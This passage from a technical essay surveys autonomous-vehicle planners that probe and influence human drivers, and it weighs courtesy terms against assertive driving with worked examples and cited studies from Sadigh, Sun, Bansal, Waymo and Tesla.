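In an invented example, the vehicle moves a distance m towards the driver's lane, and the driver brakes by an amount h that minimises h² + k(m − h)². The first term is the discomfort of braking. The second is the danger that remains if the driver brakes too little, and k is the weight the driver gives to it. The minimum is at h = mk/(1 + k), so a driver with k = 3 brakes by 0.75 for every unit the vehicle moves over, while a driver with k = 1/3 brakes by 0.25. If the vehicle doesn't move over, neither driver brakes and the software cannot distinguish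 them, but their reactions differ more the further it moves.

The example also shows a danger of best-response planning. Any driver who gives some weight to safety will brake when the vehicle pulls in, so a planner that optimizes only the vehicle's own progress can rely on almost anyone to give way. Sadigh accepts that the model would fail with a driver who wanted to obstruct the vehicle, but expects it to work in ordinary driving. The model also covers only one human driver at a time.

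More recent planners account for how the vehicle and other drivers influence each other. *Driving is a Game* (2025) combines prediction and planning through repeated best responses, and uses a Bayesian estimate of confidence to regulate the updates. It reports large improvements over existing planners in difficult interactive scenarios and consistent improvements in routine driving.

### Making drivers slow down, move over or go first

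In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) tested whether a best-response planner could change how real people drive. Ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. In the control runs, the autonomous car was rewarded only for avoiding collisions and making good speed. In the other runs, the researchers added a reward for a particular effect on the human driver.

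| Desired effect | What the planner chose to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merge in front of the driver | Lower speeds than in control runs |
| Driver moves left or right | Block two lanes, leaving a third open | Drivers moved in the intended direction |
| Driver crosses an intersection first | Back up slightly | More drivers went first |

All three effects were statistically significant. The planner found that reversing would change the driver's best response, though nobody had programmed the car to reverse as a signal. People reacted much as the planner predicted, but less strongly than a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

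The planner also influenced the human driver without an explicit instruction to do so. When its only added objective was to reach its destination quickly, it merged in front of the driver because the model predicted that the driver would slow down. Engineers should therefore expect a best-response planner with an ordinary goal to influence other drivers whenever that helps.

A simulator study with ten people can show that such influence is possible, but not how often it would work on a road. The volunteers couldn't get hurt if they failed to brake, and they met the same kinds of situation repeatedly. Drivers who often meet cars that push in may also learn to close the gap earlier.

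### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

In a second experiment, the researchers used the driver's reaction as evidence. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave the planner a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, which they measured by the entropy of its belief:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ)

The entropy of the planner's belief about a driver's type θ is highest when every type is equally likely and zero when one type has probability 1. For each possible action, the planner predicts how each type would react, updates the belief with Bayes' rule, and calculates how much the entropy would fall on average. It adds this information gain to its ordinary reward, which includes avoiding collisions. The researchers chose the relative weight of the two by trial and error.

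The software had to infer whether a driver was attentive or distracted. The attentive driver's reward came from driving recorded in a simulator. For the distracted driver, the researchers reduced the weight on avoiding collisions, much like lowering k in the example above. This models distraction only roughly. Someone looking at a phone wants to avoid a crash as much as anyone, and may brake very hard on looking up, which a driver with a permanently low weight would not do.

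Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in the simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The autonomous car nudged into their lane or braked in front of them on a highway, and inched forward at an intersection. A passive version of the car updated its belief in the same way but did not try to provoke a reaction.

Probing gave more accurate beliefs in all three situations, for both attentive and distracted drivers. Across all active and passive runs, the software assigned an average probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when people were watching the road and 0.34 when they were on the phone. These averages include the early part of each run, when the car had little evidence, but they are still well below the 0.9 that the vehicle on the ramp needs before merging.

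As the car gathered evidence that a driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less, or reversed out of the intersection. Sadigh reports that making the car probe safely took some work, because with the usual reward for safety and progress it sometimes came dangerously close to the human driver, left the road or collided.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combine the two experiments and add that active estimation also made the autonomous car more efficient. This matters because a more accurate belief has practical value only if it leads the vehicle to a better action.

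### What a probe is worth on the ramp

Suppose the 0.7 and 0.2 chances of slowing in the merge example apply only when the vehicle edges towards the lane. If it hangs back, both types of driver slow equally often, so the vehicle's belief stays at 0.6 and its best choice is to wait, at a cost of 10. If it edges over twice and merges only if the driver slows both times, the expected cost is 8.5. The two probes therefore reduce the expected cost by 1.5, minus the cost of the probes themselves.

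The vehicle can stop probing if the driver doesn't slow the first time, which happens half the time. It therefore makes 1.5 probes on average, and the plan is worthwhile only if the penalty for each probe, counting lost time, discomfort and risk, is less than 1. At the penalty of 3 per second used earlier for watching, the vehicle should drop back immediately.

A single probe has no value here, even without a penalty for probing, because the vehicle would still wait if the other driver slowed once. The probe does reduce the average entropy of the belief from 0.97 to 0.79 bits, so a planner with an entropy bonus would reward it. If the bonus were large enough, the vehicle would disturb another driver to learn something that could not change its decision.

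Dual control avoids this by including the value of information in the plan. It is called "dual" because each action both moves the vehicle and changes the information it will have. The planner works backwards through the possible reactions. If the driver slows after the first probe, merging immediately would cost 16 and waiting would cost 10. Probing again would cost 7 on average, because there is a 62% chance that the driver slows again and merging becomes the better choice. If the driver doesn't slow after the first probe, the cost is 10. The two reactions to the first probe are equally likely, so its expected cost is 8.5 before adding the cost of the probes themselves.

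This is the same calculation that a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) requires, so it is slow for the same reasons. An entropy bonus is a substitute that takes less computation, and a similar bonus worked nearly as well in the ramp simulations by Qi and colleagues. Engineers still have to tune the bonus for the situation.

Both methods depend on knowing how drivers react to probes. Suppose drivers who don't intend to yield slow down for 40% of probes instead of 20%, to avoid a collision. The vehicle would then merge ahead of them too often, and its plan would have a cost of 12.8, which is worse than waiting.

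### Later probing studies

An autonomous vehicle can't learn some of a driver's traits through passive observation, however long it watches. A driver stuck behind it at 20 metres per second, for example, can't show that they would prefer to travel at 25. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) presents a planner for such cases. It considers 30 possible values for a driver's preferred speed or following distance and chooses the actions that should change its current belief the most. It alternates five seconds of probing with five seconds of observation.

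Their first simulation used that example. After 50 seconds, the probing vehicle's most likely value for the driver's preferred speed was 23.56 metres per second, while a passive vehicle's was 19.86. The probing vehicle then slowed down to block the driver, who moved into a faster lane and travelled about 20% faster. The passive vehicle would not have intervened, because its estimate was below the software's threshold of 23 metres per second.

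In the second simulation, the lane was ending and the vehicle had to open a gap in the next lane for the driver behind it. After 70 seconds, the vehicle estimated that the driver wanted a gap of 48 metres, while the passive version estimated 109 metres. The simulated driver followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), whose formula gives a desired gap of 32 metres at that speed, so even the better estimate was about 50% too long. Still, the shorter gap required much less braking and accelerating from the surrounding cars.

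No real people took part in either simulation. The time needed is also a problem for merging, because a vehicle on a ramp has a few seconds, not 50. This kind of probing is better suited to cars that follow each other for several kilometres.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) addresses faster encounters. Its software keeps one set of probabilities for whether a driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and another for how the driver would act on each intent. For example, a cooperative driver might slow gradually or brake suddenly.

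The planner then favours actions that should reduce its uncertainty about the driver, but balances this against keeping the vehicle's predicted motion close to a target chosen for each type of behaviour. The target specifies the average motion and its spread, and controlling the two together is called covariance steering. To limit the danger, the planner also simulates 100 futures for each behaviour and rejects actions if the average penalty across the worst five is too high.

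The researchers ran each of four planners 500 times in a simulated lane merge and 500 times at a four-way intersection without signals. Three of the planners were baselines, including the 2023 method of Wang, Lyu and Dolan.

| Planner | Successful merges | Average time to merge | Successful crossings | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Lyu and Dolan | 82% | 6.80 s | 78% | 8.02 s |
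| Limits on risk, no probing | 87% | 4.72 s | 84% | 5.78 s |
| Probing with several predicted paths | 92% | 5.25 s | 88% | 6.80 s |
| Chakravarty and colleagues | 96% | 2.03 s | 94% | 4.14 s |

The new planner was the fastest and most successful in both situations, although it also drove closest to other cars. The table gives less support to probing itself, because the planner without probing was faster than both older planners that probed and succeeded more often than one of them. The new planner also differs from the baselines in several ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of its advantage comes from probing.

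The simulated drivers also made the task easier. They reacted to the vehicle without any randomness, so a probe gave much clearer evidence than it would with real people. Simulated drivers may also yield too readily. Even so, the planner had trouble in dense, fast traffic, where it had little room to probe. It sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and crashed.

At the intersection, the vehicle's small forward movements revealed the other driver's intent but also influenced what the driver did. The driver took them as a sign that the vehicle was going first, and yielded. This helps the vehicle get across but complicates inference about the driver. If a probe causes a driver to yield, the software shouldn't infer that the driver was cooperative all along, or predict that the same driver will yield next time. Sadigh and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that probing could make a defensive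 driver more aggressive, though their own software treats a driver's internal state as constant throughout an encounter.

Most driving studies probe one person at a time. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a robot moving among tens of people. The robot estimates three personality traits for each person from how they walk around it and each other. A neural network predicts how people with different traits would move, which is much faster than solving a separate optimisation problem for each person.

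In simulation, probing reduced the error in the personality estimates by 29.2% and the uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with passive observation. The software became much more confident but only moderately more accurate, which is a reason for caution. The researchers also ran two user studies with adults and tried the method as a computer game with autistic participants, but none of the participants were driving.

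### Correlation that looks like influence

A best-response model assumes that drivers react to the vehicle. A neural network can instead learn their reactions from recorded traffic. Given a path the vehicle might take, the network predicts what the other cars will do. This is called conditional prediction, and it seems to be exactly what planning requires.

The problem is that human drivers usually merge ahead when they can already see a gap opening, rather than at random. In an invented set of 1,000 recorded merges, 600 highway drivers make room and 400 do not, regardless of what the merging driver does. The merging drivers read the situation well, going ahead in 540 of the 600 cases where there is room but in only 40 of the other 400.

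In these recordings, the highway driver made room in 540 of the 580 cases (93%) where the merging driver went ahead, and in 60 of the 420 cases (14%) where the merging driver held back. A conditional predictor would learn both numbers correctly. A planner that used them to choose an action would act as if going ahead makes most drivers yield, although it has no effect.

If the autonomous vehicle goes ahead without having seen a gap opening, the driver makes room only 60% of the time. Using the costs from the merge example, the planner calculates an expected cost of about 7 for merging, compared with 10 for waiting, but the true expected cost of merging is 40.

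Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, warn that conditional prediction can be overconfident about the vehicle's influence, which makes it risky to use for planning. Interventional prediction estimates what the driver would do if the vehicle took a certain path regardless of how the driver was behaving. In the example, it gives a 60% chance that the driver makes room, whichever path the vehicle takes.

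Part of the error comes from giving the predictor the vehicle's whole future path. If the path ends in a smooth merge five seconds from now, the predictor can infer that the other driver must have made room after two seconds. Engineers can prevent this by letting each predicted reaction depend only on what the vehicle has done up to that moment. This restriction doesn't help if the recorded drivers reacted to something missing from the data, such as a wave or a glance. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that conditioning a prediction on an action does not establish how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

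Planners with explicit rules can make a similar mistake. The planner in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what another driver would do if the autonomous vehicle were absent, then attributes any change in behaviour to the vehicle. The paper acknowledges that a driver may be braking because of someone three cars ahead, but defends the assumption as a useful approximation. On the ramp, a planner making this assumption would treat a slowdown caused by traffic as evidence that edging over works.

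Probing can provide better evidence than recordings because the vehicle controls when it edges over. If the timing were random, it could not depend on whether a gap was already opening, and any average difference in how drivers behaved with and without the probe would be due to the probe. Researchers can do this with volunteers in a simulator, but drivers on a public road would not have agreed to take part in an experiment.

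### Probing people who have not agreed to it

The eight people in the attention study had volunteered, and a crash could not hurt them. A driver on a public road has not agreed to have their attention tested, probably doesn't know it is happening, and cannot opt out. The test is also most dangerous for distracted drivers, the people it is supposed to detect. An attentive driver brakes when the vehicle nudges in, but a distracted one keeps going, and the vehicle can detect this only after it has moved closer. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people accept being probed and that some may react badly.

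One defense of probing is that human drivers already do it. Sadigh and colleagues begin their paper with a driver who wants to change lanes and nudges over to see whether someone will make room. Drivers do this without asking permission, and in heavy traffic it may be the only way to change lanes. A vehicle that never probes can also endanger people, for instance by stopping at the end of a ramp.

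This is a good defence of a nudge that is part of a manoeuvre the vehicle needs to make. The other driver can see the intended manoeuvre and can refuse by holding speed. The defence is much weaker when the vehicle brakes in front of another car just to test whether its driver is paying attention. Most people would object if a human driver did that. Human drivers who nudge in also put themselves at risk, whereas an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to be hurt. When a company adds a probing bonus to its software, it changes how every car in its fleet behaves towards the people around it.

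Some probes give the other driver room rather than taking it. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the autonomous car tested whether the driver beside it was trying to merge by slowing down and shifting away. A driver who wanted the space then started to move over, and completed the merge sooner, although the car had no reward for helping. A probe like this is easier to justify, at least if it doesn't force the cars behind to brake hard.

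The ramp calculation leaves out the highway driver's losses. The vehicle makes an average of 1.5 probes to gain at most 1.5. If each probe causes the driver a loss of 1 through braking and alarm, the driver's total loss cancels the vehicle's entire gain. The planner will still probe unless its objective includes a courtesy term, which penalizes the extra loss it imposes on someone else.

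## Trading courtesy against assertiveness

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed adding a courtesy term to the planner's objective because planners that exploit people's reactions had become too aggressive. Older planners kept out of everyone's way, so their selfish objectives did little harm.

### The courtesy term

The vehicle chooses the plan with the lowest total cost:

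C = C_self + λ max(0, C_H(plan) − C_H(alternative))

C_self is the vehicle's own cost. C_H(plan) is the human driver's cost if they respond as well as they can to the vehicle's plan, and C_H(alternative) is what their cost would have been in some other situation. The courtesy weight λ sets how much the difference between the driver's two costs matters.

Suppose the vehicle's loss is 3 if it cuts in ahead of a driver and 8 if it waits, while the driver's loss is 6 if the vehicle cuts in and 2 if it waits. Cutting in therefore adds 4 to the driver's loss. If the vehicle gives that increase a weight of λ, its total loss is 3 + 4λ for cutting in and 8 for waiting, so it waits once λ exceeds 1.25. At λ = 1, the vehicle counts the driver's losses as much as its own but still cuts in, because doing so reduces its own loss by 5 and raises the driver's by only 4.

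Sun and colleagues subtract the alternative so that the vehicle isn't penalized for costs it did not cause, such as the 2 that the driver bears anyway. Subtraction alone would not change the vehicle's choice, since it lowers the cost of every plan by the same amount. The floor at zero can change it. Suppose the vehicle could also brake hard to give the driver extra room, at a cost of 9 to itself, and so lower the driver's cost from 2 to 0. Without the floor, a vehicle with λ = 2 would get a bonus of 4 for braking and would choose to brake. With the floor, it gets no bonus, so it waits. Sun and colleagues justify the floor with the psychological finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

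In the simulations, a higher weight on courtesy made the vehicle leave a larger gap when it merged ahead of a driver. If the driver was going fast enough, the vehicle merged behind. When turning left across oncoming traffic, a selfish vehicle turned immediately and forced the other driver to brake, while a courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection.

### Choosing the alternative

Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives, in which the vehicle is absent, does everything it can to help the driver, or carries on as it was. For the lane changes and the left turn, all three lead to the same result because the driver would continue undisturbed in each.

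How a courteous vehicle behaves depends on the alternative against which it measures a driver's loss. Suppose a driver wants to turn right onto a road along which the vehicle is approaching from the left. If the alternative is that the vehicle is absent or helps, the driver could turn at once, so having to wait counts as a loss, and a courteous vehicle brakes to let the driver go first. If the alternative is that the vehicle keeps its current speed, the driver would have to wait anyway. The vehicle then causes no loss by going first, so it does so however heavily it weights courtesy.

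The alternative therefore works much like a right-of-way rule. Drivers joining a main road must usually give way to traffic already on it, which fits the "carrying on" version. A vehicle using either of the other versions might brake for every side street. The "helping" version also makes the floor irrelevant, because no plan can leave the driver better off than one devoted to helping them.

Using "carrying on" as the baseline has a weakness of its own. The software replans every tenth of a second, and each time it defines carrying on as continuing the vehicle's latest action. Once the vehicle has begun to edge into a lane, the software compares its plan with continuing to edge in, which would also make the driver brake. A planner could therefore push in by small steps and incur only a small penalty for each. Engineers could avoid this by fixing the baseline at the start of the encounter.

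Courtesy to one person can also inconvenience others. In one simulation, a blocked vehicle had to use the oncoming lane, and a driver behind it wanted to do the same. The vehicle backed up to block the driver behind until the oncoming driver had passed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be practical on real roads, and that how to be courteous to many people at once remains unsolved.

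A queue behind the vehicle can reverse the result of the worked example. If waiting delays three cars by 2 units each, the total for waiting is 8 + 6λ, which is more than the 3 + 4λ for cutting in, whatever the weight λ. A vehicle that is courteous to everyone should then cut in.

The courtesy weight is hard to choose. Sun and colleagues estimated one from lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, using 100 recordings for learning and 53 for testing. Adding the courtesy term brought the simulated paths closer to the real ones and left more realistic gaps for the driver behind. This suggests that drivers allow for each other, though they also leave room to protect themselves. A weight learned this way would reproduce human courtesy, which Sun and colleagues doubt is necessarily the right target. They suggest that designers might set it higher, particularly when a car has no passengers.

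### A lane-swapping experiment

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested different levels of consideration on people. A human driver and an autonomous vehicle started in adjacent lanes and had to swap lanes before the road ended, after either 100 or 200 metres. The vehicle planned for both cars at once, to maximise

R = α R_vehicle + (1 − α) R_human

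The selfishness factor α took six values from 0 to 1. The researchers recruited 21 people and kept the 19 with a driving licence. Participants steered with a keyboard while viewing the road from above, and nobody told them that the other car was autonomous. The table combines results from both road lengths.

| Selfishness factor α | Human failed to change lanes | Vehicle failed to change lanes |
|---|---|---|
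| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

People also changed lanes fastest at 0.6, significantly faster than at 1. At 0.4 and 0.6, the vehicle took the human into account and still did at least as well as when it was fully selfish. But the 325 trials were spread over six settings, so the difference between failure rates of 4.3% and 8.3% is only two or three trials.

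The selfish vehicle also planned both cars' actions to maximise its own reward, so it predicted that the human would drive for the vehicle's benefit. Bansal and colleagues think it probably had to keep changing its plan when the human did not. Some of the advantage of a balanced setting may therefore come from better prediction rather than from consideration for the human. A selfish vehicle with an accurate model of the driver might have done better.

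Participants rated the completely selfless vehicle the least considerate of the six. It had no preference for any lane, so it wandered between lanes even after the human had finished. Among the other five, ratings of considerateness fell as selfishness rose. Ratings of safety showed no clear trend, which is unsurprising because participants were viewing a toy road from above.

### Giving the vehicle its own social value orientation

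Engineers can also set courtesy through the vehicle's own social value orientation (SVO), the angle φ that weighs its reward against another person's. The courtesy weight λ, the selfishness factor and the SVO all express the same ratio: λ = tan φ, and the selfishness factor is 1 / (1 + λ). The worked example's threshold of λ = 1.25 is an SVO of about 51 degrees, or a selfishness factor of 0.44. Bansal's best selfishness factor, 0.6, is an SVO of about 34 degrees. These conversions hold only if the costs use the same units.

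*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (Ozkan and Ma, 2021) gave a social value orientation (SVO) to an automated vehicle with a human driver behind it. The vehicle optimized only its own following distance at 0 degrees, but at 45 degrees it gave equal weight to letting the driver behind travel at the speed limit. Raising the SVO from 0 to 45 degrees reduced that driver's average gap from 31.6 to 15.3 metres, and their time gap from 2.17 to 1.08 seconds.

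Ozkan and Ma present the shorter gaps as a benefit because more cars fit on the road. But 1.08 seconds is close to the 1.0 seconds that the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) values described earlier assign to an aggressive driver, and it leaves less time to react if the vehicle brakes. The study also represented the human driver with a model fitted to one person's driving in a simulator. When the vehicle followed five speed profiles from recorded traffic, average time gaps across the traffic fell by only 4% to 8%.

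*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines courtesy as changing the other driver's likely behaviour as little as possible. In simulations of a vehicle entering a roundabout, a purely courteous vehicle kept an average of 10.3 metres from the other car and took 4.4 seconds to resolve the encounter, compared with 8.7 metres and 4.6 seconds for a selfish one. The courteous vehicle braked when the other car was closer to the point where their paths crossed, but sped up to get out of the way when it was closer itself. Clearing an intersection promptly can therefore be courteous. The simulations gave the other car exact information about what the vehicle was about to do, which real drivers do not have.

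Sometimes a merging car needs help from more than one vehicle. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained groups of simulated autonomous vehicles to make room for such a car. They found the fewest problems at an SVO between complete selfishness and complete selflessness. However, they designed the merges so that the car could get in safely only if several autonomous vehicles cooperated, which favours altruism.

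More consideration on both sides can also make behaviour unstable. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) analyses two agents with crossing paths. Each agent is penalised for straying from its path and rewarded for distance from the other. When each also counts the other's benefit from distance, the incentive to move apart can outweigh the incentive to stay on the path. With both SVOs at 22.5 degrees, the paths stayed close to normal, but near 38 and 57 degrees they became erratic and in theory grew without limit. A real car's planner limits steering and acceleration, so the car would not veer away indefinitely. The result is still a reason to test a range of settings, because a small increase in courtesy could have a large effect.

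### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo moved its cars in the opposite direction. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco because its streets are so busy. The queue in the worked example illustrates the same problem, since giving way to one person can delay several others.

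Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic. Human drivers go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

One regular rider had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo cars since May 2024. She used to avoid taking them downtown, and once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, but they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to startle her. A pedestrian was displeased when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. A driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel. Bindley also describes one that left a four-way stop at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling.

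In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because California law had no provision for citing a driverless car. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* describes a state law, due to take effect in July 2026, that makes operating companies responsible for such violations. The law gives companies a stronger reason to keep assertive driving within traffic rules, but much of the driving that annoys other people, such as a tight merge, is legal.

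Critics blame the new style for more serious incidents. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, links it to a collision with a dog, the death of a neighbourhood cat and a car that drove into a police standoff. These incidents don't show that assertiveness was the cause. A car can also hit an animal because it failed to detect it, or drive into a police scene because it failed to recognise one. The same doubt applies to a November 2026 video from San Francisco, described in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026), of a Waymo trying to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

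Waymo's main defence is its safety record. The company told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million driverless miles in five cities and had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. These figures are strong evidence about the service as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the change in driving style because they include years of cautious driving and omit cases where a driver braked hard to avoid a crash. A better test would compare hard braking and near misses on the same streets before and after the software changed.

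### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla let customers choose how assertive their cars would be through profile settings in its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" software, which a human driver had to supervise. One of the options these settings controlled was the "rolling stop". According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, this option let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 kilometres per hour) without stopping.

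The car did this only if the owner had enabled the function, visibility was good, every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise the car stopped fully.

Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and used a software update to disable their "rolling stop" function, which it had introduced in October 2020. It knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall proactive. According to the filing, Tesla decided on the recall the day after its second meeting with the regulator about the function.

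The software did what its designers intended, but they intended the wrong behavior. The filing does not describe a wrong prediction or a wrong estimate of anyone's driving style. A courtesy term would not have prevented the problem, because the term is zero when the sensors detect nobody, so it would not make the planner stop. The danger is to people the sensors have missed. The duty to stop protects them because it applies whether or not a driver has noticed anyone.

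Fortune (2023) reported that incomplete stops were also among the software faults listed in a later recall of 362,758 Teslas. Tesla's more aggressive settings continued after the earlier recall too, and a 2026 document from the Oregon Legislature lists a Fast Company article about the company's "Mad Max" mode.

A driving profile lets the rider choose how assertive the car is. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a rider might want a considerate vehicle on most days and a pushier one when late. The pushier setting saves the rider time, but much of the added risk falls on people outside the car, including pedestrians, who have no say in the choice on an ordinary road.

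### Whether people exploit cautious vehicles

Assertiveness might also benefit a vehicle by discouraging others from taking advantage of it. Game theorists model contests over who gives way as the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both lose far more. Each driver does best by convincing the other that they will not swerve.

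Suppose the human driver faces the same costs as the vehicle in the earlier merge example, 10 for giving way and 100 for a failed merge. The driver then goes first only if they believe the vehicle gives way more than 90% of the time. If autonomous vehicles give way 95% of the time, going first has an expected cost of 5, so the driver goes first. At 85%, the expected cost rises to 15, so the driver gives way.

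That reduction of ten percentage points works only if drivers know about it. A driver who still expects the car to yield 95% of the time will continue to go first, and conflicts will rise from 5% to 15% of such encounters. The pedestrian in Bindley's article was caught off guard in this way. A company that makes its cars more assertive therefore creates extra risk while other people learn what to expect.

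*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game to pedestrians, who often yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they would suffer far more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or inattentive. In an invented example, crossing now is worth 1 to a pedestrian and being hit is a loss of 10,000. If one human driver in 5,000 would fail to stop, the expected loss from stepping out is 2, which exceeds the gain, so the pedestrian waits. If only one autonomous vehicle in 50,000 would fail to stop, the expected loss is 0.2 and the pedestrian crosses.

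*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball's summary of his argument, concludes that pedestrians could cross "with impunity" wherever a car has enough distance to brake. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and autonomous vehicles could cut in on each other because the other would brake. Cars would slow down in dense city centres, and some trips would shift to walking and cycling. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving more streets to pedestrians. Whether exploitation is a problem depends partly on who should have priority, since it would also restore pedestrians' ability to cross quiet streets safely, which they had lost to traffic.

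The argument is a thought experiment about cities where most cars are autonomous, and it assumes that people trust the cars to stop. There is much less evidence of how people behave now. Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes a man in San Francisco who spent about six minutes attacking a stopped Waymo with three riders inside. The car drove off only once he had moved far enough away. The incident shows that one person can hold a cautious car in place, but not how often this happens. More assertive merging would not have helped, since the car could have left only by driving at a person.

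Toghi and colleagues note that human drivers tend to behave differently around autonomous vehicles, which makes models built from ordinary traffic less reliable. The lane-swapping experiment could not detect this because its participants did not know whether they were facing an autonomous vehicle. In the virtual-reality study of automated trucks described earlier, people kept longer gaps behind the trucks than behind cars, which is the opposite of bullying them, though drivers may leave more room for any truck. Drivers have a clear incentive to exploit a cautious vehicle, but it is unclear how much they do so on today's roads.

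### Who gains and who bears the risk

Riders gain most directly from assertive driving, because they arrive sooner. The company operating the cars can serve more rides with each one, and drivers queuing behind them also save time. But assertive driving can also make other drivers brake, leave cyclists less room and force pedestrians to step back, and these people could be hurt if the vehicle misjudges them.

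These small effects add up across a large fleet. Waymo gave 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026. At that volume, saving 30 seconds per ride would save riders almost 3,000 hours a week, and if one ride in 100 forced someone to brake hard, there would be about 3,570 hard brakes a week. The 30 seconds and the one in 100 are invented, but a company could measure the real figures. A courtesy weight determines how many seconds of a rider's time justify one hard brake by a stranger, and at present the company chooses that weight itself.

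### Whether courtesy should depend on driver type

A planner that infers driver types can treat considerate drivers worst. Suppose the vehicle's penalty for waiting is 8, as before. Its penalty for cutting in is 3 if the other driver is considerate and will make room, but 9 if the driver is aggressive and may not. Being cut off also imposes an extra penalty on the other driver, which is 4 for the considerate driver but only 1 for the aggressive driver, who is used to short gaps.

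| Courtesy weight λ | Cost of cutting in on a considerate driver | Cost of cutting in on an aggressive driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (cuts in) | 9 (waits) |
| 1 | 7 (cuts in) | 10 (waits) |
| 2 | 11 (waits) | 11 (waits) |

With no courtesy term, the vehicle takes advantage of considerate drivers and defers to inconsiderate ones, and it still does so when the term has a weight of 1. Drivers who noticed this would have a reason to look aggressive, for example by closing gaps whenever an autonomous vehicle appeared.

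Treating everyone as an average driver would remove that incentive but could be dangerous. If the two types of driver are equally common, the average cost of cutting in is 6 when λ is 0, so a selfish vehicle would cut in on everybody, including the drivers who may not make room. The vehicle needs an estimate of the driver's type to predict what will happen, even if its designers want it to be equally polite to everyone.

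The roundabout study by Wang, Sun and colleagues supports estimating courtesy separately for each driver when predicting paths. The software reproduced real drivers' paths over one second more accurately when it inferred how much weight each driver gave to courtesy than when it assumed everyone was selfish. The error fell by 19% for drivers entering the roundabout, but by only 3% for those already in it.

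The same study suggests caution about rewarding or punishing people for their estimated courtesy, because a driver who looks inconsiderate may just be facing a different sign. Courtesy was the dominant motive of entering drivers 49% of the time at an American roundabout with stop signs, 31% at another American roundabout with yield signs, and 14% at a German one with yield signs. Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute the differences to traffic rules and culture. However, the two yield-sign samples contain only 25 and 26 encounters, and each comes from a single roundabout, so its layout could explain much of the contrast.

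Designers could have the vehicle use a driver's inferred type only to predict their reaction, while applying the same courtesy weight to everyone and never planning to make anyone brake harder than a fixed limit. MOBIL, the lane-change rule described earlier, already contains such a limit. When the type is uncertain, the vehicle would have to stay within the limit even for the most easily disturbed driver it considers plausible. On the ramp, it would therefore pass up some gaps that an aggressive driver would not have minded losing.

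## Noticing that the model of a driver is wrong

An autonomous vehicle can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach a dangerous conclusion. Suppose the vehicle on the ramp assumes, as before, that drivers who don't intend to yield slow down for 20% of its probes, but they actually slow down for half of them, perhaps because a vehicle edging towards them makes them nervous. This mismatch between the assumed model of human behaviour and real behaviour is called model misspecification, and more data under the same model cannot remove it.

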